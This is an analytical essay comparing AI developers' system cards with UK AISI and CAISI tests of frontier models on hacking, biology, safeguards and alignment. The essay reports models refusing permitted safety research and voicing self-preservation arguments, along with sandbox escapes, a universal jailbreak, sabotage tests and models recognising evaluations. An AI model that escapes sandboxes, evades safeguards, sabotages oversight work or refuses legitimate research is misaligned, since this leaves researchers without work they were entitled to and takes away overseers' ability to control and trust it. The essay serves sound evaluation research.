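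Anthropic's bolder claims concern zero-days, or previously unknown security flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. Different copies of the model concentrated on different files, and another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

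Without help after the first request, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an attack that gives a stranger on the internet full control of a server. It also found flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did take full control of Linux machines when it started with an ordinary user's access.

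Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document's contents. Once Anthropic releases a report, readers can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the report in April and has not changed it since. Readers could already check a few flaws that the developers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, two widely used open-source projects, had fixed.

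Anthropic also claimed to have found thousands of other serious flaws. Its contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and the company extrapolated from that sample. The sample is large enough for a rough estimate if it is typical of the rest, but it may not be, since Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first.

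### UK AISI's results

AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within a week of the announcement. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

UK AISI also ran Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many connected steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first looking around a corporate network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

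It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that an attacker has to get through first, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulated networks had no human defenders and none of the usual defensive software. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alerts that would have exposed a real intruder.

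### The tester Anthropic did not name

Anthropic reported a similar result in the system card. An early snapshot of the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but it failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment. Anthropic attributed these tests only to "external partners", although it said elsewhere in the card that government organisations had tested the model.

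The tester was almost certainly UK AISI. Both results match the institute's, as do the caveats about missing defences. Two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card described UK AISI's ranges in much the same words, including the list of defences that a vulnerable company would lack. The only visible difference is in the expert's time, but Anthropic's figure of "over 10 hours" is compatible with the institute's figure of 20.

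If so, the card and the institute's post describe a single test, and their agreement about the network attack does not confirm anything. The post did add important details. The card reports that the model "solved" the network, but not that it failed in seven out of ten attempts, and it omits the average number of steps and Opus 4.6's score on the range.

Anthropic is the only public source for the result of one test, which the institute left out of its post. The testers put the model in a sandbox to see whether it could escape. It was very good at getting out through known flaws or careless settings, but it found no new way out of a sandbox that was properly configured and up to date.

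| Anthropic's claim | What UK AISI published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model is much better at hacking than Opus 4.6 | 22 steps on average against 16, and the first full completion | Confirms it |
| It can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself | Three completions in ten attempts | Probably the same test, with details added |
| It finds and exploits zero-days in major software | Nothing | No comparison possible |
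| It escapes badly configured sandboxes but not well-configured ones | Nothing | No comparison possible |

UK AISI therefore published no test of Anthropic's most alarming claim. Its capture-the-flag tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses, but someone planted those weaknesses deliberately.

### Confirmation and deflation

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the institute's post. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, called it an independent analysis that "backs up Anthropic's claims" about the model's skill at identifying vulnerabilities. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, called the same results "a useful reality check" and wrote that the model had fallen short of the doomsday scenario Anthropic had implied.

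Willison was right that the post supports Anthropic's general account, since the institute also found a large improvement in its own tests. But the claim he mentioned was about finding vulnerabilities, and the institute had published nothing on flaws in real software.

Quinn made the opposite mistake. He began with the institute's statement that it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and treated this as a point against Anthropic. But this was a limit of the test, because the range had no defenders and so couldn't show whether the model would beat them. Quinn also wrote that no AI had previously completed 73% of the expert tasks, but the institute had written that no model could complete such tasks before April 2025. Other models had made considerable progress on them since then.

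Some reporters covered both capabilities and limits. The Decoder described the first full attack on a simulated corporate network and added that the network was small and weakly defended. Help Net Security titled its article *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

Willison also passed on an argument from the writer Drew Breunig that defenders must spend more on finding flaws in their software than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Breunig based this on the model getting further on the range with every increase in its computing budget. UK AISI found that performance was still rising at its limit of 100 million tokens. But the range measured progress through a vulnerable network, not the search for new flaws in well-tested programs, so Breunig went beyond the test when he applied the result to software security in general.

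### A newer checkpoint a month later

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview soon completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. Quinn had counted the earlier failure on Cooling Tower as a sign of weakness. UK AISI published the new results on 13 May, going by the date in Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

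AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability does not always require a new model release. "Mythos Preview" therefore has no single hacking score. Anthropic's card of 7 April predates the May results, so someone who read only the card would still believe that the model fails on industrial ranges.

### OpenAI's levels and its own tests of GPT-5.5

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a published threshold to apply. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of hacking ability. A model reaches the High level if it removes obstacles that now limit the scale of cyberattacks. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

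A model qualifies as Critical if it can find zero-days and build working attacks of every severity, in many hardened and important real systems, without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A hardened system is one whose owners have deliberately closed off the easy ways in.

OpenAI can release a model it rates High if the safeguards are strong enough. For a model it rates Critical, the framework requires safeguards even during development, and calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them.

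OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High but below Critical. It ran the model through 15 simulated network scenarios and counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. In one scenario that GPT-5.4 had not passed, the model had to work out a network's detection rules and avoid setting off too many alarms, which would temporarily lock it out. In this respect, the scenario is more demanding than UK AISI's undefended ranges.

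Irregular, a private security company, found a similar improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long scenarios, against 5 for GPT-5.4, and the average success rate rose from 9% to 26%. Irregular thought the model might remove some obstacles to large-scale attacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". That phrase comes from OpenAI's definition of High, so Irregular was evidently judging the model by the standard of its client, OpenAI.

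The evidence against a Critical rating came mainly from an internal test called VulnLMP. OpenAI set GPT-5.5 to look for flaws in widely used, hardened programs, including browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. People supervised and redirected some of this work. The model found credible leads and sometimes gained partial control over a program's memory or behaviour, but it never produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was judgement, such as knowing which leads deserved more effort.

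These results bear directly on the zero-day route to Critical. OpenAI relied on inference for the other route, which is devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets. GPT-5.5 had done very well on the simulated networks, but it was poor at finding and exploiting new flaws elsewhere, so OpenAI concluded that it could not carry out such attacks. That is plausible, though a skilled intruder can sometimes get into a hardened network with stolen passwords and no zero-day.

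### The two institutes' results on GPT-5.5

OpenAI reported, without giving scores, that CAISI found GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag tasks and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. It also reported that specialists who probed the model by hand found only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex.

CAISI published one hacking score for GPT-5.5, eight days after the system card. It used GPT-5.5 as a comparison in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71% of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 46% and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 32%. The score supports OpenAI's description of a strong model, but CAISI did not include GPT-5.3-Codex or the full GPT-5.4, so its results can't confirm how much OpenAI's models had improved. It is also unclear whether CAISI used the same tasks in its testing before GPT-5.5's release.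 The fact that CAISI published the score suggests it did not consider this kind of result too sensitive to release.

OpenAI reported that in UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% (±12.9 points) on expert-level tasks and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% (±19.8), counting a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. The error margins are wide because there were few tasks. OpenAI did not say how many, but both percentages and both margins fit a set of 21, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15.

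GPT-5.5's 90.5% can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 73%, which is an average over single attempts. Scored the same way, GPT-5.5 got 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points, so the two models were too close to separate. According to the card, UK AISI considered GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on these tasks, but by less than the margin of error.

UK AISI's post of 13 May independently supports the high scores. Even under the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the limit, and the sixth every time without it. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models were well above that trend.

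### One success in ten, or three in ten

OpenAI and UK AISI published different results for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones range. OpenAI reported in April that the model had completed the range in one of ten attempts. UK AISI reported in May that the model had completed it in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to support that reading. If a model completes a range once in ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. For three successes in ten, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so most of each interval overlaps the other.

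| Model and version | Published by | Completions of The Last Ones | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | UK AISI, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | UK AISI, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, launch or reduced-refusal checkpoint | OpenAI, April | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-5.5, version not stated | UK AISI, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

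Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this big. Together, the April and May results for GPT-5.5 contain 20 attempts and four successes. If the success rate was the same both times, all 4,845 ways of placing the four successes among the 20 attempts are equally likely. Each group of ten gets two successes in 2,025 of them, and the split is three to one or more uneven in the other 2,820. The p-value is therefore 2,820/4,845, or about 0.58, so a gap at least this big would turn up more than half the time even if nothing about the model or the test had changed.

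The two rates may still have been different, because a tester making ten attempts would usually miss even a real rise from 10% to 30%. To have a good chance of detecting that rise, the tester would need 60 or more attempts with each version. The calculation also assumes that the April and May figures come from separate attempts, which neither document makes clear.

The checkpoint may also have changed. OpenAI did not specify whether the launch version or the reduced-refusal one produced the single success, and the institute wrote only "GPT-5.5" in May. A caption in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* calls the model on the institute's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber". This may mean that the institute had tested a different variant by then, but the institute's text does not confirm it. The computing budget probably did not change, because both documents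 give a limit of 100 million tokens for the ranges.

The May figure is therefore consistent with the card. It confirms that GPT-5.5 can complete the range, but doesn't establish how often. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded six times on this range and the earlier one three times. That difference has a p-value of about 0.37, so it would not be enough on its own to establish that the newer checkpoint was better. The newer checkpoint also succeeded on Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had failed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

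### Why these scores can't test the Critical rating

UK AISI's results give some support to OpenAI's judgement that GPT-5.5 was below Critical. A model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a hardened one, and GPT-5.5 failed on the industrial range. Its low success rate on the corporate range, The Last Ones, is weaker evidence, because the model did sometimes complete it.

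However, no score on these ranges could have overturned OpenAI's judgement that GPT-5.5 was below Critical. Even if the model had finished The Last Ones in all ten attempts, OpenAI could have replied that the Critical level is about hardened targets and the range has no defences. UK AISI built its ranges around common weaknesses, such as unpatched software and reused passwords, and let the model start inside the network. The capture-the-flag tasks can't settle the question either, because they are self-contained exercises.

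A model's score on the range is little help in judging the zero-day route. In the institute's published results, GPT-5.5 and the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones three times in ten. But on real, hardened software, the kind of target that matters for Critical, Anthropic reported complete attacks by Mythos Preview on browsers and operating systems, while OpenAI reported none by GPT-5.5. Part of that difference may come from how hard each company pushed its model and what it counted as success, and the comparison assumes that both companies described their results accurately.

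VulnLMP comes much closer to OpenAI's definition, but outsiders can't repeat it because OpenAI did not publish the list of programs, their number or the computing budget. OpenAI's definition also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. An institute could test the rating only if OpenAI first defined these terms and let the institute run the model against such targets. UK AISI said in April that it was working towards ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, and that it would also track how well AI finds flaws in real systems.

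OpenAI later used the Critical rating, again by its own decision. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, because of internal tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It added that all its earlier models had been at most High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating.

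There OpenAI described the threshold as the ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is looser than the framework's "without human intervention", and it omits the phrase "all severity levels". OpenAI was probably just simplifying the language. But under the looser wording, Mythos Preview, as Anthropic described it in April, would arguably have qualified five months before Astra did.

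## Biology and safeguards: results known mainly through the developer

Readers can compare OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities with scores that UK AISI and CAISI published themselves. They have far less to compare on biology, or on whether a model's safeguards hold, because most of what the public knows about government tests of particular models in these areas since 2025 comes from the companies that made them.

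### CAISI's biology test of GPT-5.5

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI describes CAISI's biology test in two short paragraphs. CAISI worked with other US government bodies to test whether the model could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. OpenAI reports the result in one sentence, saying that the testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in relevant abilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

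The baseline makes this more reassuring. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier and several models since, so CAISI was testing for the combined effect of all those updates. If that effect was small, general progress over those months had not given a biologist much extra help in these scenarios.

But the same sentence could describe a test too small to detect an improvement. Suppose CAISI ran ten scenarios and GPT-5 gave useful help in five. GPT-5.5 would have had to give useful help in all ten for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level by Fisher's exact test. If it had done so in nine, the p-value would be about 0.14, and a cautious tester might well report no clear increase.

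"Broad" also doesn't rule out a large gain in one narrow skill. OpenAI explains elsewhere in the card that such a gain could matter because errors compound across the many steps of a biological project. One step with a low success rate can hold back the whole project, so a model that improved only at that step could still make a real difference.

Refusals may also have affected the comparison. Frequent refusals limited what SecureBio could conclude from one of its tests of GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI had switched off the biology filters. If CAISI's reduced-refusal checkpoint still refused requests that the older helpful-only model answered, the comparison would have understated GPT-5.5's ability.

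| What OpenAI leaves out | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The scenarios and their number | Whether the test could have detected a moderate improvement |
| Scores for both models, with error margins | Whether GPT-5.5 did slightly better, the same or worse |
| Results for experts working without the model | Whether the model's help was worth having |
| Results for other developers' models | Whether GPT-5.5 stands out among the models an attacker could choose |
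| How often each version refused | Whether refusals hid some of its ability |
| The result that would have worried CAISI | How close GPT-5.5 came to it |

OpenAI also doesn't say whether CAISI tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model set to use more computing power on each answer. OpenAI generally treats results for the ordinary version as a good guide to Pro. But on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.7%, just above the experts' 80%, while the ordinary version scored below the experts.

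OpenAI cites no CAISI report for the biology finding. The GPT-5.5 score that CAISI published in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro concerns hacking.

### CAISI's finding and OpenAI's High rating

OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry, so its framework requires strong safeguards for the release. This is compatible with CAISI's mild finding, because CAISI measured the change from GPT-5, which OpenAI had already treated as High and released with the corresponding safeguards. Since the rating concerns a model's level of capability, a model no better than GPT-5 would still be High.

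OpenAI's own tests also suggest that the models' biology skills are strong and improving slowly. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert score of 22.1% on 350 virology questions that included images. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did worse than the experts' consensus answers, which scored 54%. It scored 32.3% on general biochemistry, against 31.0% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate any jump of 30 points on that test. That threshold is very loose, since GPT-5.4's score would have had to nearly double to reach it.

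On SecureBio's tests of expert knowledge, the later of two checkpoints scored higher than every human expert and was the best model or among the best. It also did well on practical tasks that it carried out as an agent, but no better than models already on the market. These results do not conflict with CAISI's finding, because a model can know more than most experts and still be only a little more useful than its predecessors.

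CAISI's result would be more directly relevant to the next level, Critical. OpenAI argued at some length that GPT-5.5 fell short of Critical for hacking. For biology, it wrote only that its tests serve as indicators for both levels, and didn't argue separately that the model fell short of Critical. A model with no broad gain over GPT-5 is unlikely to have moved up a level, so OpenAI could have used CAISI's finding to support that argument. OpenAI would then have needed to publish enough of the test for readers to judge it.

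### UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards

UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.5 for hacking. OpenAI reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak, which took six hours of expert work to develop. With it, the model produced forbidden material in response to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when it worked as an agent over several turns.

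OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration fault. OpenAI doesn't say when the institute found the jailbreak, when the fault was discovered or whether there was time for another attempt before the release on 23 April.

The six hours are hard to interpret without knowing what help the testers had. In 2025, OpenAI had let UK AISI see how its monitoring models reasoned and had switched off the system that bans accounts. An ordinary attacker would probably need much longer if the institute had similar help in 2026, but six hours is alarmingly short if it had none. OpenAI chose the requests, and these were presumably things it particularly wanted to block. That would make the result more significant, whereas the usual worry is that questions supplied by a developer make a result less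 reliable.

OpenAI's evidence that the final safeguards worked comes from other outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), whom it does not name. It reports that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns". Read literally, that phrase covers the attacks those testers found but not UK AISI's. OpenAI probably retested the institute's jailbreak, since it had changed the safeguards after learning of it, but it doesn't say so. Blocking known attacks is also only modest evidence that the safeguards would block new ones.

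The card gives a similar account of the biology safeguards but names no government tester. Persistent expert red-teamers could get the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks, and the final configuration blocked those that OpenAI had verified. OpenAI also started a bounty programme in which researchers look for a universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards after launch. The programme could find a weakness that earlier testers missed, though OpenAI chooses who takes part.

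### The dispute over relying on OpenAI's word

Shakeel Hashim criticised the release in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). He noted that Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI was releasing a model of similar hacking ability and relying on safeguards to keep ordinary users from the dangerous part of that ability. The best-placed outside tester had broken those safeguards and then been unable to check the repair, so "all we have to rely on is OpenAI's word," he wrote.

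Hashim accepted that the updated safeguards might work, and that monitoring users' requests and banning suspicious accounts gave extra protection. He did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. He complained more broadly that developers have no obligation to act on what government testers find, and argued that no developer should make the final decision about a release.

The argument in OpenAI's favour depends on those extra layers. According to the card, one automated system identifies conversations about cybersecurity and a second blocks responses it classifies as high-risk. An account that triggers enough warnings may go to a human reviewer, lose some of the model's abilities or be banned. Security professionals who need the blocked abilities can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies their identity. A person who gets one forbidden answer may therefore be stopped before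 they can complete a real attack.

How far this answers Hashim depends on which safeguards UK AISI faced, and OpenAI doesn't say whether account bans were active during the test. If they were off, a real attacker would face an obstacle that UK AISI did not. Bans are most useful against people who develop a jailbreak by trial and error, because every failed attempt can raise a warning, and less useful against someone who receives a finished jailbreak.

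The safeguard layers also work less consistently for people who reach the model through another company's product. That company can attach an identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else, but OpenAI describes this as optional. OpenAI gives no figures for how often or how quickly its monitoring catches an attacker.

Hashim was right about the final configuration, because when he wrote, the public had only OpenAI's evidence that it worked. The argument from extra layers also depends on OpenAI's description. But he went too far in writing that "we have no idea" whether the safeguards were good enough, because UK AISI's result was evidence that an earlier version of them was not. The public knew about that result because OpenAI had disclosed it, against its own commercial interest.

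A second test on a correctly configured version would have settled much of the factual dispute and still left the release decision to OpenAI. UK AISI published its own post on GPT-5.5 within two weeks of the launch. The summary in AISI's list of posts describes the model's hacking ability but doesn't mention its safeguards.

### The accounts of September 2025

The GPT-5.5 test was part of a longer collaboration. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both published what the institutes had found in their products. Anthropic described flaws in Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around Claude. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers a project on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and another on safeguards against biological misuse.

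CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, they would have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then used ChatGPT Agent to help develop an attack that succeeded about half the time. According to OpenAI, CAISI reported the attack immediately and the company fixed the problem within one business day.

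UK AISI's work on biology began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers.

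The institutes' statements are much shorter. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes no flaws and refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published almost two weeks later, does the same.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI | NIST, for CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 12 September | 12 September | 13 September | 25 September |
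| Flaws | Five examples, no total | Two in ChatGPT Agent, and more than a dozen reports on biology safeguards | None described | None described |
| Credit for finding them | Mostly to the two governments' testers together | CAISI for ChatGPT Agent, UK AISI for biology | General | General |
| Success rates | None | About 50% for one attack | None | None |
| Fixes | Patches, better detection and one redesign; one still in progress | One business day for ChatGPT Agent, no dates for biology | None described | Credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" |
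| Outside check of the fixes | None mentioned | UK AISI's opinion, relayed by OpenAI | None reported | None reported |

The accounts are consistent, but they overlap too little for this to be strong evidence that they are accurate. AISI directly confirms the companies' claim that they gave it detailed access, including non-public tools and information about safeguards, but it doesn't confirm any particular flaw or repair. The institutes would presumably have objected to a seriously false account before recommending it to readers. That is some reason to trust the companies, although recommending a developer's description is closer to repeating it than to confirming it.

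NIST and OpenAI describe the collaboration slightly differently. NIST writes that CAISI carried out the work in partnership with UK AISI. OpenAI writes that CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent and UK AISI tested the biology safeguards, and doesn't mention either helping the other. NIST may have been describing the collaboration loosely. Anthropic's account doesn't resolve this because it rarely separates the two institutes' work.

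The best evidence that any of the fixes worked is OpenAI's report of UK AISI's opinion that the full system of safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of the intensive testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have been noticed and eventually banned. UK AISI was in a good position to judge because it had attacked successive versions. However, it could still find universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much harder they had become to find.

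There is less evidence about the other fixes. OpenAI doesn't say that CAISI repeated its attack on ChatGPT Agent after the repair. Anthropic says it kept giving the institutes access to its latest systems, which would have let them test the repairs, but it reports no results from a second round of testing. Neither company says whether anyone had exploited the flaws before the institutes found them.

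OpenAI's account is more useful than Anthropic's for judging how serious the problems were. It gives a success rate, a description of the possible harm and a repair time, from which customers can estimate roughly how exposed they were. Anthropic gives more examples, but no rates, dates or severity. In 2024 the institutes published their own jailbreak results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a year later they left it to the companies that had to fix the flaws to describe them.

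AISI has since published some safeguards research of its own. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against what it called "the best defended systems". This is independent evidence that strong safeguards can fail, although the summary in AISI's list doesn't name the systems.

### Biology in Anthropic's 2026 cards

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June 2026, records an unusually close decision about biology. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

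Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as CB-1. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from a crop protection exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams without an expert in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. The graders estimated that such plans would take an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI. Every team had Mythos 5, so that estimate is the only comparison with people working without AI.

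Other results were evidence that the model had not reached CB-2. The model was weak at producing original ideas and sometimes carried out plans after noticing errors in them. In a trial where five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it doesn't know whether they would have worked.

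A second opinion from a government institute would be especially valuable for a decision this close. Anthropic names several outside contributors to its biology tests, including the consulting firm Deloitte, SecureBio and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, but no government institute. It cites findings by METR that are consistent with its separate conclusion that Mythos 5 can't yet automate AI research, but it cites no outside body's verdict on CB-2.

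Elsewhere in the same card, UK AISI has its own headings under hacking, the robustness of safeguards, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and the monitoring of the model's reasoning. Anthropic quoted the institute's conclusions in the hacking section. CAISI appears in none of the headings. It may still have tested the model on biology in private, or Anthropic may have had reasons to leave the work out.

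Four months earlier, the contents list of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 card included a biology section called "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI". ASL-4 was the level of protection above ASL-3 in Anthropic's policy. The sections before and after the CAISI section begin on the same page, so Anthropic's account of the test takes up less than a page.

UK AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, shows no biology test of Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. The institute may not have been able to test Opus 5.5 before its release, because the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute.

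UK AISI does publish some research on biology, despite the subject's sensitivity. On 26 October it posted two studies. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models is an effective safeguard, but that further training may undo it. The other tested whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Neither summary names a particular developer's model.

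## Model behaviour: where the institutes added to or contradicted the cards

UK AISI measures what models can do when asked, and also studies whether they take opportunities to do harm when nobody has asked them to. *Investigating models for misalignment*, an AISI post from November 2025, calls studying this unprompted behaviour "a significantly harder scientific problem". A model that solves a hacking task has the skill whether or not it recognises the test, but good behaviour in a test may not carry over to other situations if the model recognised that it was being tested.

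The government results below all come from UK AISI, although the public knows some of them only from a developer's card.

### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies use their own models as research assistants, including in work on how to control later models. A model could undermine that work without openly refusing it, for instance by putting a subtle bug into a monitoring program. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI tested whether four models would do this: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

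The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that has one model examine another. The examining model, here Sonnet 4.5, plays the user and invents the output of any software the tested model tries to run. Because ordinary Petri conversations often looked fake, they worked out how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, operates and gave the tested model similar tools and instructions, as if it were working inside Anthropic.

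The scenarios varied in four ways so that the researchers could see which differences affected the tested model's behaviour. The research differed in its purpose, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, and in its method, such as writing training examples. The model to be changed was either the tested model or a different one, and the tested model either worked alone or helped a user. For comparison, some scenarios had ordinary purposes, such as improving a model's mathematics.

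Another AI model graded the transcripts and flagged a small share as possible sabotage. People then read some of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms. In most of these, the tested model had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. The study therefore confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. But the researchers had no real case of sabotage to use in adjusting the grader, so nobody knows how often it would miss one.

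### Refusals

Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to help. The purpose of the research mattered most, with both models refusing safety-related work much more often than ordinary work. Overall, they refused just as often whether or not the research threatened to change the tested model itself. Opus 4.1 refused far less often, and GPT-5 rarely refused.

When the models refused, they sometimes argued that self-preservation can be legitimate, or that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. In other cases they said that an AI system shouldn't help train itself without proper human approval, or that the task was too broad. The Opus 4.5 snapshot refused somewhat less often when it could reason before acting. In some transcripts it considered refusing, decided it was overthinking and did the work.

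The researchers also ran into this behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of them format text describing the scenarios. On another project, it refused to help alter transcripts until a researcher explained in writing why the work was important. The Opus 4.5 snapshot refused even with the explanation.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the user can see it and find another way to do the job. A careful developer might also want a model to ask for human approval before changing its own training. But a model that mostly refuses work on limiting models' autonomy would slow that research in particular, and a laboratory that relied heavily on the model would notice the delay.

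Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* concluded that the model had a "substantially improved safety profile" compared with earlier Claude models. UK AISI's results neither confirm nor contradict this. It found no confirmed sabotage by either Sonnet 4.5 or the older Opus 4.1, so the test could not show an improvement. Sonnet 4.5 was less willing than Opus 4.1 to assist with safety research. This finding adds to the card but does not contradict Anthropic's broad claim, which covers many other kinds of behaviour.

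UK AISI kept developing these tests and posted an update on its methods for recent models on 27 April 2026. The developers published the institute's results for two later models. The Mythos 5 result is the roughly sevenfold rise in sabotage that Simula cites from Anthropic's June card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage and very few refusals. The institute's list of posts contains no separate report on either result.

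### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens all of these results. Souly and colleagues measured it by searching the transcripts for places where a model suggested, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and by asking models to distinguish tests from real use.

| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without reasoning | With reasoning |
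|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Models often mentioned that they might be in a test and later carried on as if the situation were real, so a mention doesn't mean that the model acted on the idea. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but UK AISI could not read its private reasoning, so its rate of zero can't be compared with the others.

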